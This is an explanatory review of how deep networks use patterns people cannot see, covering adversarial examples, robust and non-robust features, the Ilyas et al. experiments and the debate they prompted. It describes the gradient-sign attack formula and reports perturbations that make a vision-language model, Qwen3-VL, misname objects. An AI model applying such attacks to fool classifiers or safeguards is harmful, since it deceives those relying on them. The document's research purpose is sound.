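# Non-human features in deep networks and what they mean for science

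## What a non-human feature is and why it matters to science

A deep neural network is a computer program built from many layers of simple arithmetic, with settings learned from examples rather than chosen by a programmer. These networks recognise objects in photographs, read medical scans and predict how proteins fold. Some of them predict well from patterns that people cannot see, do not use or have no concept for. Researchers disagree about what those patterns are, and whether science can rely on them depends on the answer.

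### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of several categories. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review for *Nature*, describe the usual way to make one. Someone collects a large set of images and labels each as a house, a car, a person or a pet. The network takes an image as an array of pixel values and outputs a score for every category. Before training, the right category is unlikely to get the highest score. A formula called the loss measures how far the scores are from the correct label. The network has adjustable numbers called weights, and there may be hundreds of millions of them. The training program calculates whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this on small batches of images until the average loss stops falling. Finally,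 the engineers measure accuracy on a test set of images that were not used in training.

In older systems, engineers chose which properties of an image the program should measure. A deep network learns these properties during training, without anyone choosing them. The first layer typically learns to detect edges, the next one arrangements of edges, and later ones parts of objects.

Training scores a network only on its answers, so the network can learn any pattern that improves them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive property. In their simplified model of training, a property affects the loss only through how strongly it correlates with the label.

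In a toy experiment from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People use shape, but the network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. A test set with the original layout could not have revealed this, because all three rules would give the right answers on it.

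### Two ways to define a feature

A feature is a property of the input that a network computes and uses. There are two common ways to make this precise.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function from inputs to real numbers, such as one that takes an image and returns how furry it is. They rescale each function so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if the average of y · f(x) over the data is clearly positive. If cats are +1 and cars are −1, furriness easily meets this condition. The definition does not require that a person be able to compute or name f.

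This definition is too broad on its own. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) object in *Toy Models of Superposition* that "cat" and "car" seem like features but "cat plus car" does not, although all three are functions of the image. A feature must therefore also be a property that the network computes and uses.

The other definition is based on activity inside the network. Each layer turns the input into a list of numbers, one per artificial neuron. This list is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is a direction in that space, and the point's distance along that direction measures how active the feature is. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses furriness as an example. If the point lies far along the furriness direction, the network is representing the input as strongly involving fur.

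The two definitions are related but not equivalent. Any direction in a network defines a function of the image, because each image produces some distance along it, but countless functions of an image match no direction in any given network. It is also only a hypothesis that networks store what they use as directions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, find good support for the weak version, that some concepts correspond to directions, and substantial evidence against the claim that all of them do. Researchers also use the word "feature" more loosely than either definition allows. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary and nodes in a circuit among the things they call features.

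Elhage and colleagues rejected the requirement that a feature make sense to people. AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, might discover a chemical structure that matters for folding but that nobody understands at first, and it would be odd to deny that this was a feature. Barez and colleagues also allow for concepts with no natural human description, but note that most research on the insides of networks has focused on concepts that people readily understand.

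### Three senses of "non-human"

A non-human feature is a predictive feature that people cannot perceive, can perceive but do not use, or have no concept for. These three conditions are separate but easy to confuse.

A dog whistle illustrates the imperceptible. The tone is there and dogs respond to it reliably, but people hear nothing.

Some non-human features are visible to people but unused by them. Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that recognise cows well on pasture but fail when the cow stands on a beach, because they had learned to use grass as a predictor of "cow". People can see the grass too, and they get some help from context, recognising objects faster where they expect them. But they cope much better than the classifiers when that context is missing, so "unused" is a matter of degree.

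Lacking a concept is harder to illustrate, because we already have a concept for any example we can name. Suppose a supermarket's software groups shoppers by what they buy, and membership in one group predicts very well who will soon switch to a rival. The manager can read every receipt and still not know what the shoppers in that group have in common.

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) are interested in distinctions that a language model uses and for which no adequate human concept exists. Lacking a word for a distinction is not enough. As they note, Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue where English has one, but English speakers can see both shades and describe them. They argue that distinctions without a human concept are possible because the possible properties of a network's internal states outnumber all the finite descriptions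 that people could write. This argument does not show that any trained network contains such a distinction, which they accept is an empirical question.

People may also be able to learn a concept they lack. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes machine concepts that people could understand with effort or a good explanation from "alien concepts", which no translation could make understandable. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for machine concepts, but this can only work for concepts that people could understand.

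Evidence for one of the three senses is not evidence for another. The whistle is inaudible, but high pitch is an ordinary concept. The grass is visible and has a name. The receipts are all on the manager's desk. Each sense needs its own test:

- For the imperceptible: can people tell inputs with the feature from inputs without it?
- For the unused: do people's judgements change when the feature changes?
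- For the missing concept: after studying clear examples, can people say what the examples have in common, or at least pick out new ones?

Nor does superhuman accuracy establish any of the three, because a network may simply weigh familiar features better than people do.

### The panda and the gibbon

Much of the interest in imperceptible features began with adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misjudges it while people do not. The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. For each pixel value they calculated whether a slight increase would raise or lower the network's loss. This is the calculation used in training,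 applied to the image instead of the weights. Then they shifted every value by the same tiny step in the direction that raised the loss:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights, J the loss and η the added pattern. The step ε was 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record. The result still looks like the same panda to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

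That percentage is the network's own score, not its measured accuracy. The direction of the changes matters more than their size. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that random noise of the same strength tends to cancel out, whereas here a very large number of tiny shifts all push the same way. Networks newer than those of 2014 can have the same weakness. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) altered images shown to Qwen3-VL, a current open model that answers questions about pictures. In 38% of their image pairs, the model named a different object and denied that the original was there, although no pixel value had changed by more than 4 steps out of 255.

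It is less clear what the panda example shows about features. Goodfellow and colleagues took such cases as a sign that classifiers have not learned the true concepts behind the labels, and have built a "Potemkin village" that works only on ordinary data. Ilyas and colleagues argue instead that the altered pixels flip patterns that do predict the label in ordinary photographs, and they support this with experiments on specially built datasets. The panda example cannot settle the disagreement, because it shows that the network's answer depends on something people do not notice, but not whether that carries any information about pandas or gibbons.

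### Robust features, shortcuts and artefacts

A robust feature still predicts the label after any small change of a specified kind to the input. A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary inputs, but a small change of that kind can reverse its prediction. Both definitions depend on which changes are allowed, typically set as a limit on how much any pixel value may change. A feature that is robust under a tight limit may not be robust under a looser one.

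The distinction between robust and non-robust features is different from the one between human and non-human features. Grass behind a cow is robust because it survives any change too small to see, but people don't use it to define a cow. Ilyas and colleagues conflate brittleness with incomprehensibility when they call non-robust features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". If an invisible change reverses a feature and people's answers stay the same, then people were not relying on that feature. This doesn't show whether they could learn to see it, or would understand it if someone enlarged it.

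A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand for reasons unrelated to the question under study. Location was a shortcut in the stars-and-moons example. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others. Shortcuts can also be fine-grained patterns that are almost invisible to the eye.

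An artefact is a systematic pattern that arises when an instrument or method interacts with the world. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Buckner (2020) argues that some of the features networks use may be artefacts, and gives lens flare as an example of an artefact. The flare in a photograph is good evidence of the light source's position and brightness, but nobody standing in the scene would have seen the flare.

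### What is at stake for science

If a network uses a scan or a molecule to predict something that no expert can predict from the same data, the feature it relies on may be a discovery, a real property of the thing under study that people had missed. It may also be an accident of the data, like the metal token, or a product of the method, like the flare.

Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these, since each of them can score well on a test set from the same source as the training data. Psychologists met this problem long before deep learning. Geirhos and colleagues repeat a story, heard from a colleague and not taken from a published study, about rats that learned a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be telling apart subtle shades of colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision at best. This apparent ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled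 for smell.

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers can test whether the feature persists when the data or the method changes. A discovery should hold up in new data from new places. An accident of the data should disappear along with the coincidence behind it, and a product of the method should appear or disappear when the scanner, image processing or network design changes. But these checks are hard to run on a feature that nobody can see or describe, and the problem may grow. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a review of AI in scientific discovery, judges that AI's greatest successes have generally come on specific problems within established frameworks, but warns that people may find AI-generated hypotheses increasingly hard to evaluate or even comprehend.

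The evidence therefore has several questions to answer:

1. Do non-human features carry information about ordinary, unaltered data, or do they matter only in images that someone has doctored?
2. Are people really unable to perceive these features, or have they just never had a reason to use them?
3. When a network outdoes experts, does its feature survive a change of hospital, instrument and network?
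4. Can researchers find the feature inside the network, describe it correctly and turn the description into a theory that people understand?
5. If they cannot, may science use the feature anyway?

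## Networks trained on patterns people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-human features carry information about ordinary photographs. They built training sets in which faint pixel patterns were the only reliable guide to the correct class. Networks trained on these sets classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. Several other groups have since repeated the result, but they disagree about what it means.

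### Defining robust and non-robust features

The experiments rest on exact versions of the terms "useful", "robust" and "non-robust". With image x, label y and feature f as before, and 𝔼 for the average over the data, a feature is ρ-useful, for some positive number ρ, if

𝔼[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

Now let Δ(x) be the set of changes that an attacker may make to x. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some positive γ, if

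𝔼[ inf y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

where "inf" means the lowest value that any allowed change δ can produce. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more.

Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.5. If the worst allowed change lowers it by 0.1 for every image, the average falls to 0.4 and the feature still predicts the label, so it is robust. If the worst change lowers it by 0.8, the average falls to −0.3 and the feature now predicts the wrong class, so it is non-robust.

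Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as ships, dogs and frogs. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Ilyas and colleagues limited the total change to each image to 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If spread evenly, a change of that size would move each number by a little over 2/255.

Nobody can list all the features a real network uses and sort them by these formulas, so Ilyas and colleagues used two kinds of trained network as stand-ins. An ordinary network presumably uses both robust and non-robust features, while an adversarially trained network should use mostly robust ones. Adversarial training searches for the small change to each image that raises the loss most, then trains the network on the changed image with its correct label. Non-robust features don't help the network predict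 that label, because the search reverses them.

### A training set without non-robust features

The first experiment used an adversarially trained network to try to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training image, say a ship, the program picked another training image at random, say a dog. It then adjusted the dog image in 1,000 small steps until the network's last layer before the output responded to the dog image much as it did to the ship image. The result went into a new "robustified" training set with the label "ship". Because the starting image was random, whatever remained of it should have had no systematic connection with the label.

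As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network. The finished pictures still looked like the dog, but they too were labeled "ship".

They then trained new networks in the ordinary way on each set, and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images, both unaltered and under attack:

| Training | Unaltered images | Attack limit 0.25 | Attack limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
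| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robustified images produced a fairly robust network, so vulnerability to attack depends on the data as well as the training method. But that network was much less robust than the adversarially trained one.

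Other researchers have found a wider gap under different attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, allowed every pixel value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255. The adversarially trained network got 61.6% of images right, but the one trained on robustified images got only 2.0%. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, had taken such gaps as a sign that robust features alone do not make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues instead attribute the gap to non-robust features that remain in the robustified images and that ordinary training picks up again. When they used the network trained on robustified images to build a second "robustified" set, the pictures looked like those in the control set, with no visible trace of the labelled object. If they are right, the first experiment weakened the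 non-robust features without removing them.

### Training on labels that look wrong

The second experiment did the reverse, and made non-robust features the only useful ones. It had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image.
3. Alter the image slightly until the network assigns it to the target class, and label it with that class.
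4. Train a new network from scratch on the relabelled images, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

Step 3 altered the photographs using the same calculation as the panda example, repeated 100 times in small increments and kept within the limit. To a person, the resulting training set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the target class in two ways. In the random-target set, a dog might become a ship, a frog or anything else. In the fixed-target set, each class always moved to the next one in the list, so every dog became a "frog" and every frog a "horse". They built both sets from CIFAR-10 and from Restricted ImageNet, which groups larger photographs into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. The new networks scored as follows on unaltered test images:

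| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The chance score for Restricted ImageNet is harder to state because 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories it draws on are dogs.

The fixed-target scores are lower, but they are the better evidence. With random targets, the visible content of a picture is unrelated to its label, so if the alteration adds a faint trace of a robust feature of the target class, the new network can learn from that trace. With fixed targets, the visible content predicts the label very well in training but predicts the wrong label in the test. A network that learned from it would label an ordinary frog "horse", because every picture of a frog in its training set had that label. A network that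 correctly labels it "frog" must have learned from the alterations, which were the only thing connecting the training images labeled "frog" to frogs.

Ilyas and colleagues also checked how often the network gave the answer that the visible content had suggested during training. They shifted the test labels by one class, so that "horse" counted as correct for a frog. The network scored 16.2% with the shifted labels and 43.7% with the true ones, so it had relied more on patterns that people cannot see than on the visible objects.

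When they built the fixed-target set with an adversarially trained network instead, the result reversed, with the new network reaching 5.8% accuracy on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. Small changes can barely affect robust features, so these alterations carried little information about the target class, and the new network learned the visible content instead. The effect therefore depends on which network guides the alterations, as well as on altering and relabelling the images.

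### Why adversarial examples transfer

An adversarial example built for one network often misleads another, even one with a different design. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to patterns that actually predict the label. Separately trained networks tend to learn the same predictive pattern, so reversing it will mislead all the networks that learned it.

They tested this by training five network designs on the same fixed-target set, built with a network called ResNet-50. The designs that scored higher on ordinary test images also made more mistakes, after normal training, on adversarial examples built for ResNet-50. The explanation predicts this result, but five designs are a small sample, and networks that resemble ResNet-50 might score higher on both measures for some other reason.

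### The objections in *Distill*

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on these experiments. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently rebuilt the relabelled datasets and reproduced the effect. None of the commenters' replications failed. The six researchers who ran the original experiments replied to each comment in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). Four of the comments bear on what the networks had learned.

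Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much a network could learn from faint traces of robust features. He trained a classifier that could use only ten simple features, each a weighted sum of the pixel values, that provably withstand small changes to the image. After training on the random-target set, it got 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images right, well above the 10% expected from guessing. More complicated robust features might leak more. After training on the fixed-target set, the same classifier scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, as expected if robust features point to the wrong class.

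Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and said the risk of leakage was one of their main reasons for building the fixed-target set. The 63.3% in the random-target experiment therefore overstates what non-robust features can do alone, but Goh's test gives no reason to doubt the 43.7% in the fixed-target one.

**Adversarial examples that are only bugs.** Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing about the target class. He attacked one network while requiring ten others, trained on the same task from different random starting weights, to keep giving the correct answer. This steers the attack away from any pattern the networks share. When the change to each pixel value was limited, his examples misled the attacked network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Standard adversarial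 examples misled a freshly trained network 52.1% of the time.

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with his own examples. The new network got 2.5% of ordinary test images right, but 75.9% when he shifted the labels by one class, because it had learned only the visible content.

He also showed that adversarial examples can arise in data with no fragile patterns at all. His images were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds apart even if every pixel value moved by 0.9. But a deep network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a shift of 0.01.

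Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their argument required only that some do, because fixing a network's bugs would not remove those. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer between networks, and that a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images, which fits their account of transfer.

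This reply seems right, but two of Nakkiran's other points still matter. One is that the formal definition is too broad. For any robust feature, it is possible to define a second function that matches it on all natural images but differs from it on images very close to them. That function counts as "useful and non-robust" even if no network computes it. Goh (2019) found in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that the definition also groups together two quite different types of feature. The case for non-robust features therefore has to rest on the experiments, not the definition.

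Nakkiran repeated the experiment with standard adversarial examples. When he limited the change to each pixel value, his network scored 23.7% with the true labels and 40.4% with the shifted ones, so it had relied more on the visible content. When he limited the total change instead, the scores were 33.2% and 27.3%. The network learned from the invisible patterns in both cases, but whether it relied on them more than on the visible ones depended on how he altered the images.

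In 2026, Crawford and colleagues became the first to measure how common each kind of adversarial example is. They trained four more networks with the same design as the one under attack and measured how much each alteration changed their answers. A score of 1 meant that the answers changed as much as they do between two ordinary images from the two classes, and a score near 0 meant that the attack had exploited a quirk of one network. When each pixel value could move by up to 3 steps out of 255, 39.6% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 images scored below 0.1. At 8 steps, only 0.2% did. Weak attacks thus often exploit quirks of one network, while stronger ones nearly always change something that all the networks respond to. This shared response need not reflect a real pattern in the world, since networks with the same design and training data could share a fault.

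**Learning from another network's mistakes.** Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar effect without altering any images. He briefly trained a network to 63.1% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, used it to label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these images, with their wrong labels, scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set.

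In his second demonstration, Wallace trained a network to read handwritten digits and had it label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might count as an "8". A new network trained only on the clothing and these nonsensical labels then read 91.04% of real digits correctly. Wallace concluded that the labels carry information about the first network, and that the new network uses it to partly reconstruct the first, a process researchers call distillation. He considers the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues a special case of distillation.

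Engstrom and colleagues agreed that something like distillation occurs, but argued that it supports their position. Some of the new networks had a different design from the old one, so they could not have just copied its weights. They must have recovered its features, which would have helped on ordinary photographs only if they were useful there. Engstrom and colleagues also noted that distillation alone cannot explain Nakkiran's result, because his labels also came from a trained network's answers, yet the new network learned nothing useful from them.

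As Wallace's result illustrates, a network's success after training on wrong labels does not show that people cannot see the features it learned. Engstrom and colleagues themselves suggest that his first network may have called a horse a frog because of a green background, which anyone can see. In the fixed-target experiment, the evidence that people cannot see the patterns is the small size of the alterations. Ilyas and colleagues did not test whether people could see the patterns.

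**High-frequency patterns.** Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer argued that non-robust features are one case of a more familiar problem, in which networks rely on superficial patterns that stop working when conditions change. They cited networks trained and tested on photographs filtered to leave only the finest detail. These pictures look uniformly grey to a person, but the networks reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories.

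Engstrom and colleagues welcomed this as further support. It is in some ways cleaner evidence than their own, since it involves no attack or wrong labels, only fine detail that was already in the photographs. But whether such detail is imperceptible can depend on how an image is displayed, because increasing the contrast of the filtered picture makes the detail visible.

Fine detail can also mislead a network. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.0% of them, and only the adversarially trained one was right on 4.3%. When they blurred away fine detail, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 100% to 23.7% on the first group and, with a milder blur, rose from 0% to 31.8% on the second. Part of this change was inevitable, because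 the groups were chosen so that the ordinary network started at 100% and 0%. In a more informative test, Zhang and colleagues moved the fine detail from misleading photographs to other photographs, and the network gave the same wrong answer only 0.17% of the time. The detail seems to mislead the network only in combination with the rest of its original photograph.

### Do the features help other ways of learning?

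All the networks in the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues learned from labelled images. Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features would also help networks that learn without labels. They tried three such methods:

- In contrastive learning, a network learns to respond similarly to two altered versions of the same picture, for instance with different cropping and colours.
- In masked image modelling, it fills in hidden patches of a picture.
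- In diffusion, it learns to remove noise that the program has added.

After this training, a simple classifier learns to read the label from the network's internal activity.

Li and colleagues built robustified and control datasets in the way described above, and trained networks on them with each method. They divided the accuracy for each method by its accuracy after training on the original images. This corrects for methods that do poorly on any data. For a set of features g, the overall score is the lowest of these ratios:

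usefulness of g = min over methods T of [ accuracy of T trained on g ÷ accuracy of T trained on original images ]

The methods included ordinary training with labels. A score of 1 would mean that the features did as well as the original images under every method. The worst-case scores were as follows:

| Features kept in the images | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.791 | 0.672 |
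| Non-robust | 0.307 | 0.134 |

Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 categories. With ordinary labelled training, the non-robust features did much better there, at 0.645.

Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods, even when the design was the same. This divide was not absolute. An attack aimed at the standard contrastive training goal left a classifier with 70.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a simplified version left it with 33.20%. A direct attack on a classifier trained with labels left it with only 0.78%.

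Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one learning method, not "real" features. They compare these features to a backdoor, a mark that someone plants in the training images of one class. A network will learn to rely on the mark, which predicts the label perfectly but carries no information about the objects in the pictures. They argue that features people use should help under many learning methods.

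Success with one method does not prove much, but the comparison with backdoors holds only in part. The fixed-target network had to classify photographs that nobody had tampered with, and these contain no planted mark.

A low score on this test also does not show that a pattern is unreal. In the non-robust dataset, a picture labelled "ship" may look like a dog, with only a faint pattern to connect it with ships. Training with labels pushes the network to learn that pattern, but without labels nothing in the training makes it more important than the visible dog. In the robustified dataset the visible content matches the label, so almost any method will learn something relevant. We would therefore expect the low scores even if the faint patterns carried genuine information about ships.

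Suppose an early tumour leaves a very faint trace on a medical scan. A network trained only to fill in missing patches of scans, without diagnoses, might well miss the trace, since it makes almost no difference to the picture. The trace would then fail the test that Li and colleagues propose, even though it is a sign of the tumour. So while a high score across methods is good evidence that a feature belongs to the general structure of the images, a low score only shows that some methods do not pick it up.

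### New photographs and medical images

A more direct test is whether the features still predict the label in images from a new source. In a modest version of this test, Ilyas and colleagues took the networks trained on relabelled CIFAR-10 images and ran them on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs on which classifiers generally do somewhat worse. The fixed-target network scored 44% and the random-target network 55%. The patterns therefore predict labels beyond the original test set, although both sets contain the same sort of pictures.

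In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-target experiment on five sets of small medical images, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and retinal scans. Networks trained only on the altered, relabelled images beat chance on all five. They scored 59.24% on the tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on the pneumonia X-rays, where chance is 50%. Mouton and colleagues do not report a fixed-target version, so leaked robust features may account for some of this accuracy.

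They also tested the networks on images damaged by blur, noise, altered contrast and similar changes. These changes are artificial and no substitute for scans from another hospital. On undamaged tissue slides, an ordinary network that could use every feature scored 88.55%, and an adversarially trained one scored 76.08%. On damaged slides, the adversarially trained network did better, scoring 45.78% compared with 24.89% for the ordinary one.

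## Why networks come to use such patterns

Networks trained on relabelled images learned invisible patterns that also helped them classify ordinary photographs, but that result doesn't explain where the patterns come from. One explanation is that they come from the data, because photographs contain many weak clues that a network learns to combine during training. A rival explanation is that they come from the network itself, which stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Researchers have tested both explanations on small mathematical models in which they know every feature in advance.

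### Adding up weak clues

Suppose a classifier must tell two classes apart, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, from 10,000 numbers. Each number is 0.04 · y plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of any one number matches the label only 51.6% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 keeps the mean at 0.04 · y but divides the standard deviation by √10,000 = 100, to 0.01. The mean is then four standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.997% of the time.

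Now someone shifts every number by 0.08 against the label. Each shift is less than a tenth of the noise in that number, so it would be hard to notice on its own. But the average also moves by the full 0.08, from 0.04 · y to −0.04 · y, so its sign is wrong about 99.997% of the time.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a model in which each input contains d independent numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with mean η · y and variance 1, where y is the class (+1 or −1). Once η reaches 3/√d, the sign of their average gives the correct class more than 99% of the time. Shifting every number by 2η towards the other class gives them exactly that class's distribution. As d grows, each number can be a weaker clue to the class, and a smaller shift is enough to reverse them all.

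Their full model also has one robust input. It equals the label 95% of the time and the opposite of the label otherwise. Its value is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.08 cannot change its sign. A classifier that used only this input would be right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. Ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on the weak inputs because together they are more accurate on unaltered data.

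Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can have both advantages here. If the robust input is right with probability p, a classifier that errs on at most a fraction δ of unaltered examples is right under attack at most this often:

δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered data can be at most 19% accurate under attack. An attacker can take an example of class +1 whose robust input is correct and make its weak inputs look like class −1. The result looks exactly like an unaltered example of class −1 whose robust input is wrong. Examples with a wrong robust input make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 1% error can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It therefore resists the attack on at most a fifth of the examples whose robust input is correct. Those examples make up 95% of the data, and 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19.

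More training data would not help, because even the best possible classifier for unaltered data is vulnerable. Transfer between networks also follows from the model, because any two classifiers trained on this data will add up the same weak inputs.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in simple classifiers of handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave them none. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only the strongly correlated pixels was also robust. Adding more pixels raised its accuracy but reduced its robustness.

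The example depends heavily on the noise being independent. If every pair of the 10,000 numbers had a correlation of 0.01, the average would be right only about 65% of the time. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually much more correlated than that. Photographs may still contain many nearly independent clues, perhaps in combinations of pixels, but that is an assumption, which the example does not test.

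### Two ways to measure distance

Ilyas and colleagues developed a more general version, in which the data form two bell-shaped clouds:

x ~ N(y · μ, Σ)

Here μ is the centre of the cloud for class +1, and the other cloud is centred at −μ. The covariance Σ describes how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. A classifier that has learned μ and Σ uses the sign of xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ as its prediction. When the measurements are uncorrelated, this means weighting each one by its class +1 mean divided by its variance.

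Suppose one measurement has mean y and standard deviation 1, and a second has mean 0.1 · y and standard deviation 0.02. Their weights are 1 and 0.1/0.0004 = 250, so the classifier relies almost entirely on the second. This is reasonable because the second measurement predicts the label very accurately.

The classifier in effect measures distance in standard deviations, so a change of 0.2 in the second measurement is very large, at ten standard deviations. The attacker's limit is set in ordinary distance, by which 0.2 is small, so the change uses little of what the limit allows but still reverses the classification. Ilyas and colleagues describe vulnerability as this mismatch between the geometry of the data and the distance that limits the attacker.

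They prove a formula for the mismatch, using an attacker who pays a price C for the size of the change instead of facing a fixed limit. If the data have variances s₁, …, s_d along their d main directions, their formula for the extra loss from the attack is equivalent to

Σᵢ [ C·sᵢ / (C·sᵢ − 1) ]² − d

For a given total variance, the extra loss is smallest when all the variances are equal, that is, when the cloud is round. With C = 2 and two variances of 1, the extra loss is 6. With variances of 1.4 and 0.6, it is about 36, nearly all of it from the narrower direction. The formula contains no means, so it measures how much the attack raises the fitted model's loss, not how often the predicted label changes.

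A second theorem describes what robust training does. The learned means stay correct, but each variance s in the learned covariance becomes

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where 1/λ grows with the strength of the attack, at least while the attack is weak. Take 1/λ = 0.01 in the example above. The first variance hardly changes, from 1 to 1.02, but the second rises about thirtyfold, from 0.0004 to 0.0122. The weight on the second measurement drops from 250 to about 8. Accuracy on unaltered data falls from almost 100% to about 96%, while accuracy under an attack of size 0.2 rises from almost zero to about 56%.

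Robust training thus treats a precise measurement as if it were noisy. Ilyas and colleagues compare this to imposing a prior, an assumption about which features to trust that is made before seeing the data. The measurement itself is sound, just as body temperature is a useful sign of illness even though a change of only a few degrees matters. A rise of two degrees means more to a doctor than a rise of two beats per minute in pulse. If the non-robust features of photographs are like this, they are real properties of the images, and they are "non-robust" relative to a limit that people chose.

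Making a classifier robust does not always make it less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces an accurate one that is not robust.

### Storing too many features

The rival account starts from superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions. Suppose each feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1 in the layer, and is active to degree aᵢ. A later layer that reads off feature j gets

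aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i other than j

The first term is the correct value and the rest is interference. The product vᵢ · vⱼ measures how much two directions overlap, and is zero when they are at right angles. In 20 dimensions, at most 20 directions can all be at right angles. If a layer stores 100 features in those 20 dimensions, the typical overlap (the root mean square) must be at least 0.2.

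Overlap between features does little harm on ordinary inputs, because most features are inactive most of the time and the network can learn a threshold that removes small false readings. But an attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. If a feature had overlaps of size 0.2 with 99 others, changing each of the others by 0.05 in the right direction would shift its reading by 99 × 0.2 × 0.05, or about 1, which could be as much as switching the feature fully on.

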